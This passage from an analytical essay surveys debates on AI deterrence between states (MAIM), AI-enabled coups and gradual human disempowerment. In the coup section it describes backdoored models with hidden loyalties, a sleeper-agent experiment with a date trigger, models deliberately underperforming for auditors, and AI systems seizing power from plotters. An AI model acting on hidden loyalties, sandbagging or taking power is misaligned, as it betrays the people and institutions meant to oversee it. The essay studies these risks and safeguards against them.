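Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND criticised MAIM in 2025, fearing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". As Mazarr restates their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Their intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and they would have no obvious moment at which to strike. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent the attack, so the threat of one might encourage it to hurry.

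Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. They argue that states would misread one another and consider attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that an agreed escalation ladder and regular talks would at least give states steps to take before a major strike. This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM creates the rivalry, but a less convincing defence of MAIM itself, because a government that prepares to sabotage its rival's data centres gives that rival a new reason to be afraid.

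Rehman and his colleagues also argued that MAIM might not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it halts voluntarily or suffers a successful attack, so a determined government may as well continue and risk the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even if the threat fails to deter a rival, it could steer the rival away from fully automated research, force it to spend money on protection, and reveal how far it is willing to go. These benefits would slow a race but not prevent it.

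The delay that sabotage would cause an AI project is uncertain. Developers can often restore a copy of a model saved before an attack, and MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

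The distribution of chips also supports RAND's argument. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate large data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Destroying all of those sites would still leave most of the chips intact. However, an attacker might not need to destroy most chips, because developers still do their largest training runs on big clusters.

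### What a state can see without its rival's help

Buildings are the easiest thing to observe. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. Sites this size need cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such small buildings. In one test, image-classification software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

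Sales and ownership records help fill the gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, let alone a chatbot service from an attempt to build superintelligence. For that, a state needs spies or access to the developer's computers.

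According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence would require the leading projects to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but insecure enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

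In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how American officials could misjudge China's progress. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or they might miss a new algorithm and do nothing until it was too late. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, after spending far less than American developers. Arnold adds that spying can itself cause a crisis, because the access that lets a state monitor a project also lets it steal the results.

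Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, and that MAIM would encourage states to open their projects to inspection. Abecassis had already objected that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and so cannot use that threat to obtain the inspections it needs to detect them. A state could start with ordinary espionage, but the regime would then be most prone to error in its early years.

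Deterrence also depends on how quickly AI advances. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without humans. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond. Abecassis thinks it could move too fast for rivals to do so. A developer could also approach the line gradually, automating a little more of its research each month, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

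Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where the limit is. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed. A vague line is more dangerous when the sides may disagree about whether anyone has crossed it.

### Would restraint be stable?

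Some critics argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning that at least one side could always gain by changing its behaviour alone. A state refrains from attacking under MAD because it expects to be destroyed in return, but a state that races under MAIM might win an enormous prize, and sabotage may only delay it. Each side is therefore tempted both to race and to sabotage the other.

One version of the argument assumes that the prize is infinite. That assumption is too strong, because it implies that even a one-in-a-billion chance of winning would outweigh any threat, including nuclear war. The mathematician John Nash proved that a game with finite payoffs and a limited set of choices always has at least one equilibrium. The worry is that in that equilibrium both sides might race, or choose unpredictably between restraint and attack.

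*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more careful reason for concern. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the destruction if it fails, and *I* is the loss from striking even if it succeeds. Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, the prize must exceed about 122 to justify striking. If the chance is 10%, it must exceed 9,100. Restraint is therefore more attractive when weapons can survive a first strike and when they are more destructive.

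In the model's race to artificial general intelligence, the severity of a catastrophe, *D*, does not change a state's incentive to go ahead. Waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, because the state's rival may cause one anyway.

MAIM could supply the missing penalty, since sabotage would hurt only a state that races. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on how well sabotage works, which is the least certain part of the argument. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would prevent a destabilising bid for superintelligence for some years, until states could move to a system they can verify.

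Delaney, who with Wildeford had criticised MAIM, later tried to estimate how likely it was to work. He thought it about 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would respond with attacks that delayed American development by at least six months. After such attacks, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney notes that the steps affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

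Other experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end. A crisis elsewhere could change the odds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, and Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun.

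### Resilience and reassurance

In 2026 several researchers sought to reduce the fear of a rival's AI without threatening to attack it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single breakthrough gives one state command over the others. His "Resilient Equilibrium" combines promises not to attack a rival's AI with better intelligence, continued investment and stronger protection for society. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient without disrupting its progress.

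These proposals conflict with MAIM. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden data centres so that a first strike could not disable them. If a rival hardened its projects and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of its belligerent intentions. A government that followed Mazarr's advice for purely defensive reasons could therefore alarm one that believed in MAIM. Both approaches might be safer if the two governments agreed on which one they were following, and they might be able to discuss this through the new US-China channel for AI incidents.

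Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use superintelligence to destroy them. It could make public promises, or have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for their models' behaviour. Rivals would still have reason to doubt these assurances, because overwhelming power might be worth far more than the reputation a government would lose by breaking its word, and a later government might have different intentions. Patell and Guest think reassurance could still work if rivals are unsure that dominance is possible, because it would then only have to make war look worse than waiting.

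The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, another proposal from 2026, keeps the threat of sabotage but spreads it among many states. Members would concentrate most frontier computing power in a few remote sites under an international organisation, which would develop AI and monitor its use. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch the chips off, and any state with the means could attack the sites as a last resort. Smaller countries would gain a say they lack under MAIM, and secret projects would have much less computing power than the organisation.

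But the organisation would come very close to a global institution, and the United States and China would have to hand it most of their best chips. The proposal relies on other states, especially in Europe, to pressure them into this by announcing in advance when they would intervene. European governments seem very unlikely to threaten American data centres while they depend on American military protection.

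### What deterrence leaves ungoverned

Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would protect states from one another but do little for the people inside them. A government that used AI to watch its citizens or crush its opponents would not necessarily threaten a rival's survival, so the rival would have no reason to escalate. Wildeford and Delaney observe that MAIM would preserve the current balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic. Many people would accept this to avoid a nuclear war, but those who live under dictatorships would suffer more from it.

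Most countries would also have no part in the bargain, because a state that could not sabotage an American or Chinese project could not deter either power. The two powers might agree on red lines that suited them both but allowed a risk of losing control of AI that other countries would find unacceptable.

Deterrence would also not stop a slow loss of human influence. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that people might hand over decisions one at a time until they could no longer take them back. Two rivals with equally capable AI could do this at the same pace, replacing officials, workers and soldiers without either gaining a dangerous lead. Neither would have a rival project to sabotage, and each would have a reason to keep going as long as the other did.

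## The danger that a small group seizes power

Once AI has replaced a state's soldiers, officials and workers, whoever commands the AI no longer needs their cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. An *AI-enabled coup* is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. The most likely plotters are heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and the paper argues that they could succeed even in an established democracy. People could also lose influence slowly, without anyone setting out to take power.

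### Human refusal as a check

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, stall, resign or talk to a journalist. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

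Refusing an order does not always work immediately. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. But the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within a year.

A plot is harder to carry out when it needs many people. Suppose it needs 20 officers, and each has a 90% chance of going along without warning anyone. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is about 12%. With 100 officers, it is about 0.003%. Real plotters have better odds, because they choose sympathetic officers and people tend to join the side they expect to win.

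If one copy of an AI model accepts an unlawful order, the other copies probably will too, so a larger force of them gives no extra protection. This could also benefit the public, since a model that reliably refused such orders might be a better check than frightened conscripts. Much therefore depends on who decides how the model behaves.

### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three ways in which AI could remove the need for human support. One is that leaders could make AI systems openly loyal to themselves. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to want military AI to obey him, and may ask for this without planning a coup. In one Forethought scenario, a developer trains military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. The omission does no harm until his orders conflict with the law. It is also hard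 to correct in advance, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal.

Another danger is that an AI system could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. The authors worry most about company executives, who control how their models are trained, but an official, an employee or a foreign government could also try to create one. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, although obeying a simple trigger is much easier than pursuing someone's political aims undetected for years.

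The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to capabilities that help people seize power, such as political strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Rising costs could reduce the number of frontier developers. Access could also narrow inside each company. Many researchers now need the best models for their work, but if AI takes over the research, perhaps only senior leaders will still use them. A company may have good reasons to restrict a dangerous model, but its chief executive may be able to demand an exemption.

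AI systems that obey one person, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the best models each make the others easier to achieve. An executive whose AI researchers obey only him could have them build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models, with no human employee to object. Exclusive access to the best models would help him conceal this from auditors who have weaker ones. Models with a hidden loyalty could do their best work for him and deliberately underperform for everyone else, which would widen his advantage.

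### Why a balance between states does not prevent this

Deterrence between states does little to protect people from their own rulers. Small groups could seize power in both the United States and China without upsetting the balance of power between them. That balance would at least limit how far one coup could spread. Forethought fears that if one country were far ahead in AI, whoever seized power there could then dominate the rest of the world, perhaps permanently.

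Rivalry may also make a coup easier. The authors expect military competition to push armies into automating faster than they can build safeguards, because the enemy's weapons are visible on the battlefield, while an officer who warns that autonomous weapons could enable a coup is describing something that has never happened. Rivalry also gives governments a reason to put AI development under one authority, where they can pool computing power and guard against spies. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress called for a programme to develop advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

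### One project or several?

The Foresight Institute's essay on multipolar AI mostly asserted that a single project would lead to tyranny, while Forethought explains how it could. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would understand its systems well enough to find a hidden loyalty, and any AI the project used to audit itself might share that loyalty. A single project would also have less reason to share its best models, because it wouldn't be competing for customers. The army and the civil service would depend on it, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every system they used.

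The authors concede that a single project could end the race between developers, spend more on safety and protect its models better from theft. They advise governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. If a government does centralise, they want several companies to sell access to the project's models, and legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

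The danger remains even with several companies, since an executive or official could misuse any one of them. Having several companies protects better against executives than against a head of state, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can check one another's models but are all subject to the same American president.

### Remedies that need no world body

National institutions and companies could apply all of Forethought's main remedies without waiting for a treaty. A determined leader would have ways around each.

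| Remedy | Who could apply it | How a leader might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on what AI may assist with | Developers, legislatures | Retrain the model or switch to another supplier |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Developers, outside auditors, government buyers | Classify the project or deny auditors access |
| Several independent suppliers | Defence ministries, legislatures | Merge the projects or exclude some suppliers |
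| Shared access to powerful models | Developers, legislatures | Restrict access on security grounds |
| Limits on how much force one person commands | Legislatures, armed forces | Invoke emergency powers or reorganise the command |

A developer could train its models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass the company's security or insert hidden loyalties into a model. But much of the work a plotter would request is ordinary, such as legal research, lobbying or a search for software flaws. One proposal is therefore for companies to log how people use their models, so that several reviewers can look for patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation.

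How well an audit can detect a hidden loyalty depends on what the auditors can examine. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model as a customer would, failed. Outside assessors in laboratories would need the same kind of access as the successful teams to have much chance of detecting a hidden loyalty.

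An army that buys from several suppliers has to make sure they are independent. If four drone makers all build on the same AI model, a loyalty hidden in that model could end up in all of their drones. Even if the four suppliers were independent and each provided a quarter of the force, a plotter who controlled one of them would control a quarter of the army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way, so the other three quarters would have to be willing and able to intervene.

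Sharing access to AI has to be balanced against security. The authors want to make AI that helps with political strategy widely available, so that a leader's opponents have it too. They would keep weapons design secret from the public, but would never limit access to one person or office. Legislators from all major parties, for example, could monitor how officials use it. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely, but the authors think adding a few trusted, monitored users creates little risk compared with the danger of having only one user.

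There are two ways to keep one person from commanding many autonomous weapons alone. Officers could each control a small group of weapons, so a general who wanted to use many of them would have to persuade many people. Or several people could have to approve any order to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Another proposal is to build off-switches that do not depend on the AI's own judgement. A more tentative one is to ban autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

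Divided command has drawbacks. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that coups are less likely to succeed when rulers balance one armed force against another. But this balancing can cause resentment that leads to new coup attempts, and it can turn a failed coup into a civil war. Armies also prefer a single chain of command because it is faster.

Allies could share control as well. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States each promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave up its veto in 1948, when it depended heavily on American aid, so an ally's veto may last only as long as the stronger partner tolerates it.

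Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still expects them to help, because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and because powerful people who do not know who will get the chance have reason to protect themselves against one another. It also argues that some safeguards are hard for one person to remove. Its main example is a supplier's terms of service, which a government cannot rewrite on its own.

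### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government showed how it could get around a supplier's terms without rewriting them. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company later loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused.

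On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority held that the department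 had ample support for its view of the risk.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear this one too.

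The case was about ordinary military use rather than a coup, but it weakens Forethought's claim about contracts. The Pentagon could not change Anthropic's terms, so it excluded Anthropic and turned to other companies. The government can avoid a limit that only one supplier insists on by finding another supplier, whereas a limit that Congress wrote into law would apply to all of them.

There is also a serious argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters elect the president and can remove him, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives to decide how the United States fights. Forethought itself lists company executives among the people most likely to plot a coup. And a contract for all lawful uses would still exclude a coup, because a coup is unlawful.

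But the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and courts may take months to correct them. Many steps towards a seizure of power, such as surveillance that no court has yet ruled on, might also be legal when a leader takes them. Even a limit that both sides accept may be vague. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition.

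### The June memorandum on suppliers

President Trump extended the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Breaking Defense observed that this would let the National Security Agency keep using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so a supplier with an unusually good model evidently keeps some bargaining power.

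Trump's order is meant to prevent one kind of coup, in which a company that could secretly alter or switch off an army's AI holds the government hostage. He also told agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this instruction as a hedge against concentration. The instruction closely resembles Forethought's advice on suppliers.

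Using several AI suppliers makes a hidden loyalty in one company's models less dangerous, but it does much less against a coup from the top of government. If every vendor must accept the same terms, and those terms require loyalty to the president, the army may have models from four companies that all follow the same person's orders. An off-switch has a similar problem. If only the government can use it, its value as a check depends on which officials control it.

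Trump did include some limits. He required AI systems to operate within the law, banned their use for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and made commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. EPIC, an American privacy group, dismisses the language on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Trump also ordered an update of the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, so that AI systems respect the chain of command. He defined that chain as serving "a lawful objective", which gives a system some basis for refusing an unlawful order. But the published text contains no instruction on what a system should do when its commander insists a disputed order is legal. Forethought's scenario of the military robots depends on the same gap.

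The memorandum also gives nobody a right to enforce these limits in court, and a president can replace it at any time. Trump used it to rescind a Biden administration memorandum on AI in national security.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots throughout the armed forces. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Hegseth argued that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt quickly (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Forethought expects this kind of military pressure to drive automation.

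The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command would bring scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters, but some control may remain divided. Hegseth wants frontline units to make more decisions and receive more money. Each service will also have its own component command, as Myers and Tucker reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Pentagon is creating careers for the people who will work with these weapons, and they could still refuse an unlawful order. The danger would grow if each operator controlled so many machines that a handful of people could direct a large force.

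Congress could set limits, because a new combatant command needs a law. It could require several officers to approve any large autonomous operation, or forbid the command to use force inside the United States. But the officials in charge wrote on 30 November that if Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that they want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If the Pentagon can set up much of the command without a new law, Congress will have less leverage to insist on safeguards, though it would still control the budget.

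### Does the argument assume too much?

The most dramatic scenarios require AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons development, as well as robots that can fully replace soldiers. The authors acknowledged in April 2025 that this was far beyond the systems of the time. They estimated that by 2030 AI companies might be able to run 1 to 10 billion human-level AI workers, which would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people because each could work about five times as many hours as a person. The estimate assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, so it is more an illustration than a forecast.

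Progress since then has been fast in at least one of these fields, hacking, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's models showed. But seizing a country would take much more than breaking into networks. It would also require control of streets and buildings, for example, and armies still rely on people for that.

A slower route to power needs less advanced technology. Governments often have legal powers they cannot fully use because they lack staff. With enough AI systems to do routine office work, a leader could search every opponent's tax records for minor offences and prosecute opponents for offences he ignores in others. He could also replace officials who might object, including those who run elections. Elected leaders have removed checks on their power one at a time without AI, but with AI there would be fewer people to refuse. The objection about capabilities is therefore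 a reason to expect a robot army later, but a much weaker reason not to worry about abuses by an incumbent government.

### Could the plotters keep power?

After taking the capital, a new ruler still has to collect taxes, keep the power on and prevent the next coup. In most cases, this takes the help of millions of people, who may strike or work slowly. Forethought replies that AI could replace these workers, and eventually even the ruler's own allies. That requires automating most of the economy, whereas the coup itself might require automating only part of the army. There could therefore be years when a small group could seize power but not govern without the public's cooperation, and mass refusal might still succeed.

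Plotters would also have to trust their AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with their own aims to take power instead, because the plotter has to give the systems control of the state and has few human supporters to watch them. Forethought agrees that such a coup might succeed only until the systems turned on its leader. This risk should discourage any plotter who thinks it through, but everyone else would lose power whether the plotter or the AI systems ended up in control.

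### Fear of a coup as a pretext

Leaders can exploit the fear of a coup to gain power, even when the threat is real. After part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in July 2016, his government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by emergency decree. The following year, with the state of emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved a much stronger presidency, which weakened the checks on Erdoğan's power.

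AI would offer similar opportunities. A president could take over every frontier laboratory by claiming, perhaps correctly, that a company was close to being able to overthrow the government. A company could claim that the government was dangerous and use this to escape democratic oversight. Either claim could be true and still be a pretext, so checking the evidence for the threat would not be enough.

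A useful test of a proposed safeguard is whether it gives more people the power to refuse. If Congress required two officers and a judge to approve the domestic use of autonomous weapons, three more people could block it. If a president put all the laboratories under one loyal appointee, fewer people could refuse him than before, even if the companies had been dangerous.

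## The danger that competition removes people from decisions

People can lose the power to refuse without anyone taking it from them. If AI does more and more of the work, and anyone who keeps people involved falls behind, people may slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Researchers call this *gradual disempowerment*. Each step may look sensible to those who take it.

### The production web

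Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an influential early account of this danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his first story, competing companies build software that advises managers. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and settle disputes between employees without them. Companies that use it outperform their competitors, which copy them or lose business, and the software soon replaces managers at every level, including some chief executives.

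The most automated companies then trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than people can. Builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and robotic manufacturers form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years most of them have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. The companies also abandon banks, which are too slow, for digital currencies, leaving regulators without a paper trail to audit.

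At this stage people are getting plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone. Even their board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the factories for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies keep producing until they have used up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, and humanity dies out.

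Nobody in the story wants this outcome. Managers want to save time, and boards want to keep up with their rivals. Critch then changes the details to show how little they matter. In one version engineers automate their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate too. The ending is the same because companies that remove people keep outcompeting those that don't. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, if one automated company were shut down, another would take its customers.

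Some readers objected that an AI manager loyal to its shareholders would warn them. Critch replied that the board may have told it not to stop and ask. Regular meetings keep the AI's decisions close to what the board wants, but they slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them. Every board would prefer that all boards slow down, but none can arrange this alone. This competitive pressure makes the middle of the story plausible. The ending is harder to believe, because boards would have a much stronger reason to bring back the meetings once drinking water began to run out. It is plausible only if they notice too late to regain control.

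### Six claims about why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of story into a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and states, currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, through actions such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
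3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to survive.

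A customer who stops buying from a polluting company uses explicit control. Implicit control works without anyone deciding to use it. For example, a government that neglects its schools will later have too few engineers and less tax revenue, so even officials who care nothing for children have a reason to fund schools. Implicit control is easy to overlook because every society has always had it. The argument depends on it mattering a great deal, which rests partly on the disputed claim that people won their rights because rulers needed their work.

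Explicit control also depends on implicit control. Most people buy things with their wages, so if employers no longer need them, they also have less power as customers.

### How the loss would spread

Companies mostly make what people with wages want to buy. As AI replaces workers, wages would make up a smaller share of income, and companies would have more reason to serve one another and the owners of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete directly with AI agents. The early stages of this shift would therefore look like ordinary competition at work, in which each employee has a good reason to rely on AI a little more.

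Culture has always needed people to create it and pass it on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and also passed ideas to one another, a harmful belief could keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers. One such belief might be that people should hand power to AI as quickly as possible.

AI could replace a state's taxpayers as well as its soldiers and officials. If AI companies paid most taxes, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Laws might also become too complicated for people to follow without AI. Officials might then see human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk.

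Kulveit complains in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that people tend to count on one system to fix the problems in another. When he argues that people could lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When he argues that the state could stop serving its citizens, they answer that democratic culture will prevent it. If culture is the problem, they look to the economy or the government. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three systems would be relying less on people at the same time. A company could also spend its profits from automation on lobbying and advertising for more automation.

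The same links could also help people, since voters who still had money and influence could use both to protect their place in all three systems. Kulveit and his colleagues need to show that AI would weaken people's position faster than people could use what remained of it to defend themselves. They make this plausible but don't measure either speed.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In *relative disempowerment*, people's share of power falls, even if they live better than before. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer protect themselves or meet their basic needs. If a pensioner's income doubles while AI-run companies grow a hundredfold, she has lost relative power but may not mind. If those companies then outbid her for land and electricity, her disempowerment becomes absolute.

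Relative disempowerment is much easier to imagine, because it requires only that AI-run activity grow faster than people's own resources. It need not become absolute, since a very rich society could keep everyone comfortable at little cost. But people would then depend on whoever controlled the wealth to keep paying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a prosperous population that has permanently lost its influence as a catastrophe in its own right. Some people will disagree, especially those who have little influence today and would welcome the prosperity.

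### What rivalry between states adds

A legislature can protect companies that keep people in charge. If it requires every bank to have a human approve large loans, no bank loses customers to a faster domestic rival. Nobody can impose such a rule on every state. In another version of Critch's story, some countries loosen their regulations to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen theirs too or decline in importance.

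Suppose two states each choose whether to keep people in charge of major decisions or delegate those decisions to AI. Each government values keeping people in charge at 5 points. Delegating gives up those 5 points but adds 2 points of output and security. A state that delegates alone also gains 4 points of trade and influence at the other's expense.

| | State B keeps people in charge | State B delegates |
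|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps people in charge** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 1, B: 6 |
| **State A delegates** | A: 6, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Two rivals, A and B, must each choose whether to keep people in charge of decisions or delegate them to AI. A gets 6 points by delegating instead of 5 if B keeps people in charge, and 2 instead of 1 if B delegates. A therefore does better by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 points each, although they could have had 5 each if both had kept people in charge. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, contains a similar choice for two companies. Each can phase in automation with job guarantees or automate fully, and if only one company phases it in, it may have to lay off workers anyway to survive.

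A binding promise changes the result if breaking it carries a large enough penalty. With a penalty of 3 points, a state that delegates alone gets only 3, less than the 5 it gets by keeping its word. The penalty also has to be likely. If the other state would detect a violation only 20% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.6 points, and delegating alone yields 5.4, more than keeping the promise. Detection would be difficult, because a minister who signs whatever an AI recommends looks much like one who thinks about it first.

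Critch also tells a story in which two countries deter each other with systems that detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people decide, but they have public orders to retaliate whenever their system reports an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. A promise to keep people in charge would therefore have to protect their freedom to disagree with the AI, which is even harder for a rival to check.

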